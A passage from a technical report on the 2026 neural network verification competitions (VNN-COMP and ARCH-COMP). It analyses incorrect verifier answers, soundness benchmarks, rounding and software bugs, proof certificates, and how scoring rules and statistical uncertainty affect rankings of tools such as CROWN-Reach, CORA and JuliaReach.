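| Submitted input | Recomputed output | Result for the tool | Refutes another tool's "verified"? |
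|---|---|---|---|
| Within the permitted set | Violates the specification | Full points | Yes |
| Within the permitted set | Within 0.0001 of a violation | Full points | No |
| Within the permitted set | Further from a violation | Incorrect | No |
| Outside, however slightly | Any | Incorrect | No |

In the example above, the input 1 would still earn full points even though the specification holds. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but an input that only nearly violates the specification no longer counts against a tool with a valid proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output can differ from the exact value that many verifiers use.

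### Incorrect answers in 2026

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect:

| Tool | Incorrect answers | Benchmarks with the most |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Sentence classification (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classification (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classification (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
| Act | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
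| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

These totals combine false "verified" answers with "falsified" answers that lack a valid counterexample. Both receive the same 150-point penalty, but a false "verified" answer could put an unsafe controller into service, while an engineer who replays an invalid counterexample will quickly see that it doesn't work.

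Most of Agate's total comes from the bug in the code that writes its counterexamples. On the sentence classification benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 662 real violations, so Agate's 661 rejected answers there probably had correct verdicts but unusable counterexamples. The bug does not fully explain the image generation benchmark, where the organisers rejected 18 of Agate's answers, presumably all "falsified". α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 instances, so at least five of those 18 verdicts were themselves wrong.

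Ladner and colleagues do not explain the errors of NeuralSAT and nnenum. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, yet its incorrect answers rose from 5 to 94. If the listing is accurate, the cause is probably outside the tool, in the instances, the software around it or the way the organisers checked counterexamples. The exact test of the input may be the cause, because rounding can push a value just outside its permitted range.

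### Logic formulas as networks

A benchmark whose answers are known in advance can expose a false "verified" even if no tool finds the counterexample. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built one such benchmark, SAT ReLU, from 100 random logic formulas, half of which have a solution. Each formula has 2 to 100 variables, which can be true (1) or false (0), and consists of clauses such as "a or not b or c". A solution makes every clause true.

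Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer, one input per variable and two outputs. Ladner and colleagues do not give the exact weights, but the following construction has the right size. For the clause "a or not b or c", a neuron computes ReLU(b − a − c). If all inputs are 0 or 1, this equals 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these values over all clauses, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

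The network also accepts fractions, so the second output, y₂, is used to exclude them. For each input x, two more neurons compute ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. y₂ is the sum of these values over all inputs. A counterexample must have y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and one exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

Solutions in this construction make y₁ exactly 1, so an upper bound that rounding lowers to 0.9999999 would wrongly rule them out. This may be what happened to SuperSimple, whose 14 incorrect answers all come from this benchmark. Its 31 correct "verified" answers look doubtful for the same reason. If every input is one half, no clause with three different variables causes a penalty, so y₁ reaches 1 even when the formula has no solution. Bounding each output separately, as SuperSimple appears to do, should therefore prove almost nothing. NNV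 and n2v proved none of the 50 instances without a solution.

### Hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues instead train networks to contain known errors. For half of the images in a small synthetic data set, they choose a slightly altered version and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin while classifying other nearby points correctly. This makes the error hard to find with the attacks that verifiers usually try before attempting a proof. In two networks they examined, the average distance from a planted error to a correctly classified point was less than 0.001.

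The researchers then searched for the planted errors themselves with strong attacks, using up to 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps. They kept the 206 that survived, spread over 25 of their 26 networks. A tool that reports "verified" for any of these instances must be wrong. Converting the published percentages into counts gives:

| Tool | False "verified" | Hidden counterexamples tested |
|---|---|---|
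| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 206 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |

One bug in the auto_LiRPA library caused the errors of both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. An average pooling layer averages small patches of an image, moving a fixed number of pixels from one patch to the next. The library computed bounds as if this number always equaled the patch width, so when patches overlapped, the bounds were wrong and it gave no warning. With neuron splitting, both tools "verified" the same ten false properties, so comparing their answers would have made the wrong ones look correct. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's errors occurred on a tanh network and two vision transformers.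 Its developers suspect Gurobi's quadratic solver, but nobody has found the exact cause.

No tool gave a false "verified" on the ReLU networks without pooling. This is somewhat reassuring for ARCH-COMP, whose controllers are small and, as far as their descriptions show, have no pooling layers. But it doesn't establish that the tools are sound, because a tool can also avoid a false "verified" by leaving an instance undecided. PyRAT did this on every instance of these networks that had a hidden counterexample.

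VNN-COMP's 2026 version of SoundnessBench is a weaker test of soundness than the original. Its 60 instances use two networks, neither of which contains any of the layer types that caused false proofs in the original experiment. α,β-CROWN now finds 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck 39, and once a tool finds the counterexample in an instance, that instance no longer tests the tool's proofs. The benchmark still exposed α,β-CROWN's only incorrect answer of the year, even though the tool's own team had proposed the benchmark. New networks with overlapping pooling, tanh layers and newly planted errors would restore much of its value.

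### False violations in closed loops

Replaying a counterexample takes more care when the network controls a plant, because the tool has to solve the plant's differential equations and ordinary numerical solvers only approximate the solution. Suppose a state starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own value, and the specification requires it to be at least 2.7 after one second. The true value is about 2.718, so the specification holds. Ten Euler steps give 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.594, which looks like a violation. A hundred steps give about 2.705, which meets the specification.

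Practical solvers are far more accurate than Euler's method, but a violation is convincing only if it is much larger than the solver's error. Feedback can also amplify a small error. In VerticalCAS, the highest of nine scores determines the advisory, so when the top two are nearly equal, a tiny difference in the state can change the advisory and the rest of the flight.

Set-based analysis avoids this problem. The tool starts from the failing state alone and computes sets, usually very narrow, that must contain the true trajectory. If one of these sets lies entirely outside the safe region, the violation is proved whatever the numerical errors, but it remains unproved if the set only overlaps the boundary. CORA and JuliaReach confirm violations this way, while CROWN-Reach relies on ordinary simulation, as Sasaki and colleagues describe.

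The difference doesn't affect the main 2026 verdicts. On the airplane and the double pendulum, CORA and JuliaReach confirmed CROWN-Reach's violations using set-based analysis. VerticalCAS moves in discrete steps, so its simulations have rounding error but no integration error. The evidence is weakest for immrax's violation on the single pendulum, which rests on one simulated run. No other tool's result can confirm it because immrax assumes continuous feedback.

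ARCH-COMP could check violations much as VNN-COMP does. Each team would submit the starting state, along with any disturbance or pilot choices, and the organisers would replay the run with a set-based solver.

### Rounding in a closed-loop proof

A "verified" answer doesn't come with a run that a reader can replay. CORA returned 21 definite verdicts in 2026, and 14 of them were "verified", including the one for CartPole's reduced initial set. Readers have to either trust the code or rerun it, and rerunning it would reproduce any bug.

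Rounding can make such a proof fail. If the exact upper bound on a state is 1.00000003 and the limit is 1, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the bound to 1 and the check passes. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up prevents this by keeping the true value between the bounds. JuliaReach's plant solver does this with interval arithmetic. PyRAT's developers claim that it remains sound despite rounding, but only on a CPU. α,β-CROWN can use 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, so the size of its rounding errors depends on the settings.

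In 64-bit arithmetic, a single rounding error is around 10⁻¹⁶ for numbers near 1, far smaller than the excess in a typical reachable set. It is unlikely to change a verdict unless the margin is almost zero. The pooling bug suggests that ordinary programming errors, which careful rounding does not prevent, are the greater danger.

### Proofs that another program can check

A tool can also write down its proof so that a small, separate program can check it. Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) for z between −1 and 1, and the tool claims that y never reaches 1.5. The proof might have two cases:

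- If z ≥ 0, then y = z. Combined with z ≤ 1, this contradicts y ≥ 1.5.
- If z ≤ 0, then y = −z. Combined with z ≥ −1, this also contradicts y ≥ 1.5.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every z and that each one ends in a contradiction. In a larger network, each case has hundreds of linear inequalities, and the proof supplies a multiplier for each. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier, adds the results and checks that the sum is impossible, such as 1.5 ≤ 1. The tool may have searched a long time for these multipliers, but checking them takes only arithmetic. The checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

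Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this kind of proof to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). On aircraft collision avoidance networks, they obtained proofs in almost all cases and reported minimal overhead. Proofs can take up a lot of storage, however. If a tool splits on 20 neurons in every combination, it creates about a million cases, and with 300 eight-byte multipliers per case, the proof takes up roughly 2.5 gigabytes.

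Zhou and colleagues object that such proofs are tied to one verifier. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer address this in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025) with a common format that records how a tool divided the problem into cases. The proof is smaller, but the checker does more work because it must itself show that each case is impossible. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), by Elboher, Isac and colleagues, considers tools that first replace the network with a simpler one. It requires one proof about the simpler network and another that the result carries over to the original. VNN-COMP's organisers list compulsory proofs only as a long-term goal.

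A closed-loop certificate would need such a network proof for every control period and would also have to cover the plant. The plant part can be simple to check. Suppose x changes at the rate −x and starts between 0.9 and 1, and the tool claims that it stays between 0.8 and 1 for 0.1 seconds. Within that range, the rate lies between −1 and −0.8, so in 0.1 seconds x can fall by at most 0.1 and cannot rise, which keeps it between 0.8 and 1. Using the claimed range to bound the rate is valid because x would have to leave the range before its rate could fall outside these limits. The tool may have tried many ranges before finding one that works, but the checker evaluates the equation only once.

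The complete certificate would contain five kinds of claim:

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The boxes cover the initial set | Compare their bounds |
| The command stays within a given range | Check the network proof |
| The plant stays within a given set during the period | Evaluate its equations over that set |
| The final set of one period fits inside the next starting set | Compare the two sets |
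| The sets satisfy the specification | Compare them with the safe or goal region |

CROWN-Reach's quadrotor proof uses 1,024 boxes and 50 control periods, so the checker would have to process 51,200 network proofs and at least as many plant steps. If checking one network proof and one plant step together took a hundredth of a second, the whole check would take about nine minutes, compared with 58 minutes for the original analysis. The descriptions of the tools that participated in 2026 contain no mention of certificates, but the tools already compute most of the sets that a certificate would contain. Cruise control would be a good first test because JuliaReach proves it with only one box and 50 control periods.

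## How results become scores and rankings

ARCH-COMP's organisers do not rank the tools, but readers can easily rank them by adding up the verdicts in the results tables. Readers must then choose what to count and how much weight to give each item, and these choices can affect the ranking as much as the tools' performance does.

### Three ways to count the same verdicts

The table below shows how many instances each tool decided in 2026, according to Sasaki and colleagues' published results. A tool decides an instance if it returns "verified" or "falsified" for the full initial set.

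| Method of counting | CROWN-Reach | CORA | JuliaReach | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every instance | 21 | 20 | 15 | 23 |
| Without VerticalCAS | 13 | 12 | 11 | 15 |
| Equal weight per benchmark | 10 | 9.5 | 8 | 12 |

VerticalCAS accounts for eight of the 23 instances, one for each combination of four climb rates and two pilot rules. JuliaReach has results for only one of the rules, so it trails CROWN-Reach by two instances instead of six if VerticalCAS is left out. In the last row, each benchmark is worth one point, split equally among its instances. For example, CORA decided one of the two double pendulum controllers, so it gets half a point for that benchmark.

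CROWN-Reach leads in all three rows, and no choice of weights could put another tool ahead of it, because it decided every instance that CORA or JuliaReach decided. The order of CORA and JuliaReach depends on the weights. Outside VerticalCAS, CORA decided two instances that JuliaReach did not, the quadrotor and the standard navigation controller, while JuliaReach decided one that CORA did not, the less robust double pendulum controller. JuliaReach would overtake CORA if the double pendulum instance counted for more than the other two combined.

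Whether CORA's CartPole result counts affects the ranking more than the choice of weights does. CORA's proof covers only a reduced initial set, so the table excludes it. A reader who missed the asterisk and counted the result would give CORA 21 instances in the first row, 13 in the second, level with CROWN-Reach, and 10.5 points in the third, enough for first place.

immrax has no place on this scale. It analysed six instances, all with continuous feedback, so its verdicts concern different systems. A score of six out of 23 would count problems that it cannot yet model as failures, and a score of six out of six would credit it with answers to questions that nobody asked the other tools.

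### VNN-COMP's formula

VNN-COMP publishes a ranking, so its rules have to settle such matters in advance. Ladner and colleagues describe a calculation with three steps:

1. A tool gains 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each incorrect one. "Unknown", a crash or a timeout earns nothing.
2. The organisers divide the tool's points on each benchmark by those of the best tool there and multiply by 100. A negative result becomes zero.
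3. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so the maximum for the 24 benchmarks of the regular track is 2,400.

On the benchmark built from logic formulas, for instance, CORA gave 99 correct answers and one incorrect one, for 990 − 150 = 840 points. The best tools had 1,000 points, so CORA scored 84.

The second step gives all benchmarks the same weight. In a plain count of instances, the sentence classification benchmark would make up 32% of the total, because it has 1,080 of the 3,373 instances. Under the formula, its share is about 4%. As a result, individual instances have very unequal weights. A correct answer on cersyve, which has 12 instances, adds 8.3 points to the final score, 90 times as much as a correct answer on sentence classification.

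This explains an odd result in the 2026 ranking. Bright solved 2,048 instances and came seventh, while NNV solved 1,991 and came fifth. Bright scored at least as high as NNV on each of the 11 benchmarks it entered, and finished 190 points ahead across them. But NNV also earned 339 points on eight benchmarks that Bright did not enter, despite solving only 197 instances there. NNV therefore ranked higher because it scored on more benchmarks. Someone whose network resembles those in Bright's 11 benchmarks would do better to start with Bright.

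Ranking the tools by the number of instances solved would leave the first four places unchanged. Bright would rise to fifth, NNV and CORA would each drop one place, and Act and SuperSimple would swap ninth and tenth.

A tool's score also depends on how other tools perform. On the ViT image classifiers, tools were scored against Act's 200 "verified" answers, some of which may be wrong. α,β-CROWN solved 123 instances and scored 61.5. Without Act, it would have scored 100, and Vibecheck would have scored 90 instead of 55.5. A tool can also score 100 without solving every instance, as α,β-CROWN did on a traffic sign benchmark where it solved 36 of 45.

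### The price of a wrong answer

One incorrect answer cancels 15 correct ones. A guess that is right with probability p scores 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, so guessing raises a tool's expected score when p exceeds 93.75%. The threshold is lower for guesses of "verified", because a false one is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample. If the other tools miss half of the counterexamples, a wrong guess loses 70 points on average, and the threshold falls to 87.5%. The share of instances where the property holds can easily exceed that in a benchmark whose designers have removed most of the violated instances.

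The floor of zero limits how much repeated errors can lower a score. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct and 86 incorrect answers on sentence classification, which adds up to −3,270 points, so it scored zero. It would also have scored zero with 65 errors, so the last 21 made no difference. On SoundnessBench, its eight incorrect answers outweighed 27 correct ones. If all 94 errors had been "unknown" instead, NeuralSAT would have gained about 140 points and taken third place from PyRAT. Many of those errors may come from rounding in the counterexamples, so rounding could have decided the order of third and fourth place.

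Earlier editions used other rules. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes a 100-point penalty, as well as a bonus of two points for the fastest tool on an instance and one point for the second fastest. A counterexample earned 10 points if random tests and simple attacks had failed to find one, and one point otherwise. That rule would probably have reduced the points for most counterexamples in 2026, because SuperSimple's basic search found 85% as many as α,β-CROWN.

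When scores include a speed bonus, small measurement decisions can change the ranking. In 2021, ERAN, a verifier developed mainly at ETH Zurich, ran some benchmarks on the CPU and others on the GPU, which had a longer start-up time. When the organisers subtracted the same start-up time in both modes, ERAN scored 581.1 points and OVAL, from the University of Oxford, scored 582.0. When they subtracted the time measured for each mode, ERAN scored 643.4 and OVAL 581.8. The order could also depend on how the organisers settled contradictory answers, so they awarded third place to both tools.

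The 2025 rankings were similarly sensitive to the scoring rules, even without a bonus. Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of scores, one with a tolerance for counterexamples and one without. NNV scored 796 points without the tolerance and 697 with it, while nnenum scored about 740 both times, so the two tools swapped fifth and sixth place.

### Adding up running times

VNN-COMP's current formula ignores speed. ARCH-COMP's tables give a time for every verdict, and there are several ways to condense these into one number. Outside VerticalCAS, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all decided ten instances in 2026. Their times on those ten give the following results:

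| Summary | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 51 s | 63 s | 95 s |
| Geometric mean | 4.6 s | 4.1 s | 1.9 s |
| Geometric mean, with a minimum of 1 s per instance | 4.6 s | 4.2 s | 3.4 s |

The total and the geometric mean rank the three tools in opposite orders. The total depends mostly on the longest runs, and JuliaReach spent 66 of its 95 seconds on TORA's "remain" instance. The geometric mean of ten run times is the tenth root of their product, so doubling any one of them raises the mean by 7%, whether the time goes from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds or from 66 to 132.

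The geometric mean suits comparisons of ratios, since the ratio of two tools' means equals the geometric mean of their ratios on individual instances. But times below a second affect it strongly, and these are the least reliable. The last row of the table therefore uses one second for every shorter time, as VNN-COMP did in 2021 when it awarded speed bonuses. JuliaReach still leads, but by a much smaller margin.

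Total runtimes can mislead when tools decide different instances. CROWN-Reach took 3,732 seconds to reach 21 verdicts, and the quadrotor accounts for 93% of that time. JuliaReach took 919 seconds to reach 15 verdicts, but that total excludes the quadrotor, which JuliaReach could not verify from the full initial set. CROWN-Reach looks four times as slow partly because it proved more. Without the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach's total is 266 seconds, compared with 464 for CORA.

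The penalised average runtime, or PAR-2, takes failures into account. An instance that a tool fails to decide within the time limit counts as twice the limit, and PAR-2 is the average over all instances. It therefore needs a common limit, and Sasaki and colleagues do not state one. The following table applies three hypothetical limits to the 15 instances outside VerticalCAS:

| Time limit | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
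|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10.1 s | 11.3 s | 9.9 s |
| 60 seconds | 37.6 s | 44.2 s | 49.9 s |
| 1 hour | 1,473 s | 1,209 s | 1,981 s |

Each time limit produces a different winner, although JuliaReach's lead at 10 seconds is only about 1%. The teams would also have chosen other settings if they had known the limit. CORA, for example, stopped without a result on the less robust double pendulum controller after 5.6 seconds.

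VNN-COMP's time limits differ between benchmarks. PAR-2 counts a failure as twice the time limit, which would be 40 seconds on sentence classification and 232 on ACAS Xu. A PAR-2 average would therefore depend heavily on the limits each benchmark's designers chose.

### Plots instead of a single number

A cactus plot avoids the choice of a limit. It sorts each tool's running times from shortest to longest and shows how many instances the tool can decide as the time allowed for each one increases. For the same 15 instances, the curves pass through these points:

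| Time allowed per instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 seconds | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 100 seconds | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 1,000 seconds | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 13 | 11 |

JuliaReach has decided the most instances after one second, CORA after ten seconds and CROWN-Reach after an hour. However, the plot does not show which instances each tool decided. At 1,000 seconds, CORA and CROWN-Reach have each decided 12, but CORA's include the quadrotor and CROWN-Reach's include the less robust double pendulum controller. Cactus plots also weight every instance equally, so in a plot of all VNN-COMP instances, sentence classification would get about three tenths of the weight.

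A performance profile divides each tool's time on an instance by the fastest tool's time, then shows how many instances the tool decided within a given factor of the fastest. JuliaReach was fastest on six of the 15 instances, CROWN-Reach on five and CORA on two. CROWN-Reach decided ten instances within a factor of ten of the fastest time, and JuliaReach and CORA decided nine each.

Performance profiles make easy and hard instances comparable, but the curves depend on which tools are compared. CROWN-Reach took 104 times as long as CORA on the quadrotor, which counts heavily against it. Without CORA in the comparison, CROWN-Reach would have been the fastest tool on that instance with the same proof.

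### What a tool adds to the others

An engineer who can install several tools may care more about what each adds to the others than about which one is best. The usual way to measure this is to compare them with the virtual best solver, a hypothetical tool that uses the fastest successful tool for each instance. On the 15 instances outside VerticalCAS, it decides 13, the same number as CROWN-Reach alone, but takes 255 seconds in total compared with CROWN-Reach's 3,731.

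The engineer doesn't know in advance which tool will be fastest on each instance, but could come close to the fastest time by running all three on separate machines and stopping them as soon as one finishes. For the 13 decided instances, this would take 3 × 255 = 765 seconds of machine time, a fifth of what CROWN-Reach uses alone.

A tool's marginal contribution is the amount by which the virtual best solver gets worse without it. Measured in instances decided, the contribution of all three tools is zero, because at least two of them decided each of the 13 instances. Measured in time, the contributions differ enormously:

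| Tool removed | Instances lost | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 0 | 57 minutes |
| CROWN-Reach | 0 | 17 minutes |
| JuliaReach | 0 | 15 seconds |

CORA's contribution comes almost entirely from the quadrotor benchmark. JuliaReach was fastest on the most instances, but the other two tools also decided all of those instances within seconds, so the time saved hardly matters to someone verifying one controller.

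The zeros in the middle column show a weakness of marginal contribution. If two tools solve exactly the same hard problems, each makes the other redundant, and neither gets any credit for them. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit instead. The three tools join a collection one at a time, and each gets credit for the instances that no earlier tool had decided. A tool's Shapley value is its average credit over all six possible orders.

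The Shapley value is simple to calculate for counts of instances, because the tools that decided an instance share its credit equally. Each tool gets a third of a point for each of the ten instances that all three decided. CORA and CROWN-Reach get half a point each for the quadrotor and the standard navigation controller, and CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach get half a point each for the less robust double pendulum controller. The totals are 4.83 for CROWN-Reach, 4.33 for CORA and 3.83 for JuliaReach, which add up to the 13 decided instances. But like a performance profile, a tool's Shapley value changes when another tool joins or leaves the comparison, even if the remaining tools perform as before.

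### How much depends on the choice of benchmarks

Scores with one decimal place imply more precision than the data support. Thousands of instances would be enough if they were independent. But instances from the same benchmark often share a network, a file format and a type of question, so a tool that cannot handle one instance will probably fail on many others.

Statisticians express this dependence as a correlation ρ between instances of the same benchmark. A benchmark with m instances is then worth about

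m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The 80 instances of the drone stability benchmark LSNC-ReLU all share one network, and each tool solved either all of them or very few, so ρ must be high. If it were 0.9, the 80 instances would carry about as much information as one. Even with a ρ of only 0.1, the 1,080 sentence classification instances would be worth about ten.

An estimate of uncertainty should therefore resample whole benchmarks. For VNN-COMP, this means drawing 24 times at random from the 24 benchmarks, with repeats allowed, adding up the scores, and doing this thousands of times. The spread of the totals indicates how much a score depends on which benchmarks were chosen.

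α,β-CROWN beat Vibecheck by 65 points in 2026. The two tied on 13 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN was ahead on nine and Vibecheck on two. The traffic sign benchmark alone accounts for 39 of the 65 points. Resampling gives the lead a standard error of about 45 points, and by a rough calculation Vibecheck would come first in about one resample out of twenty. α,β-CROWN's first place is therefore likely but not certain to survive a different selection. Vibecheck's lead over PyRAT is much safer. It scored at least as high as PyRAT on all 24 benchmarks, so no resample could reverse their order.

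ARCH-COMP's 12 benchmarks only weakly support ranking CROWN-Reach above CORA. When every benchmark has equal weight, CROWN-Reach leads by half a point, and that lead comes entirely from the double pendulum. If 12 benchmarks are drawn at random from this set, with repeats allowed, the chance of leaving out the double pendulum is (11/12)¹², or 35%, and in that case the two tools tie.

A sign test leads to a similar conclusion. It gives the probability that one of two equally good tools would win at least the observed number of benchmarks by luck. If ties do not count, a tool has to win six out of six for this probability to fall below 5%. CROWN-Reach's verdicts differ from CORA's on only one benchmark and from JuliaReach's on only three. If two tools could be compared for speed on all 12 benchmarks, one would have to be faster on at least ten. In 2026, no tool was clearly faster than another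 on more than six.

The suite can therefore show that a tool decides a particular instance, or that it is a hundred times as fast as another tool on that instance, but not which tool is better on average. The uncertainty is even greater than resampling and the sign test indicate, because both treat the benchmarks as a random sample of control problems, when the participants selected them.

### Whether to rank at all

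Sasaki and colleagues explain that each tool has strengths that a single report cannot fully show. ARCH-COMP's older reason for not ranking tools, that its problems are diverse, isn't sufficient by itself, since VNN-COMP ranks tools on problems that range from malware detection to power grids.

VNN-COMP did not rank tools at first. Bak and colleagues describe the first edition, in 2020, as a friendly competition in which participants tested their own tools. A year later the event had standard file formats, hardware run by the organisers and a scoring formula. Ranking probably helped bring about these changes, because a competition that names a winner must define a correct answer, a time limit and the penalty for an error. ARCH-COMP, which does not rank tools, has adopted a common server but still has no common time limit or standard problem format.

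A ranking may also attract participants. VNN-COMP, which ranks its entrants, had 13 tools in 2026, compared with four in ARCH-COMP's unranked neural network category. But this is weak evidence, because VNN-COMP tools don't need to analyse a plant, and a team that expects to finish last might prefer an unranked event.

There is also a practical argument for an official scoring formula. If the organisers publish only verdicts and times, readers will make their own rankings, and many will probably count solved benchmarks or add up times without noticing that a tool used a reduced initial set or has no result for the quadrotor. An official formula would at least be public, and participants could criticise it before they saw the results.

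However, developers have a reason to work towards whatever the formula rewards. Under VNN-COMP's rules, supporting one more type of network can earn more points than solving a hundred more sentence classification instances, and a proof in one second earns no more points than a proof just before the time limit. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the leading tools "seem to converge" on one approach, which computes linear bounds on a GPU and combines them with branch and bound. This may be the best method available, but a competition that rewarded something else, such as proofs that another program can check, might have encouraged other approaches.

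For ARCH-COMP, the small number of benchmarks is a stronger reason to avoid an overall ranking than their diversity is. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach can each come first on the same 15 instances, depending on the time limit, and the data provide no basis for preferring one limit. Some comparisons that need no weights or time limits are more useful than a ranking to someone choosing a tool. For example, CROWN-Reach decided every instance that CORA decided in 2026 and one more, while CORA verified the quadrotor in about a hundredth of CROWN-Reach's time.
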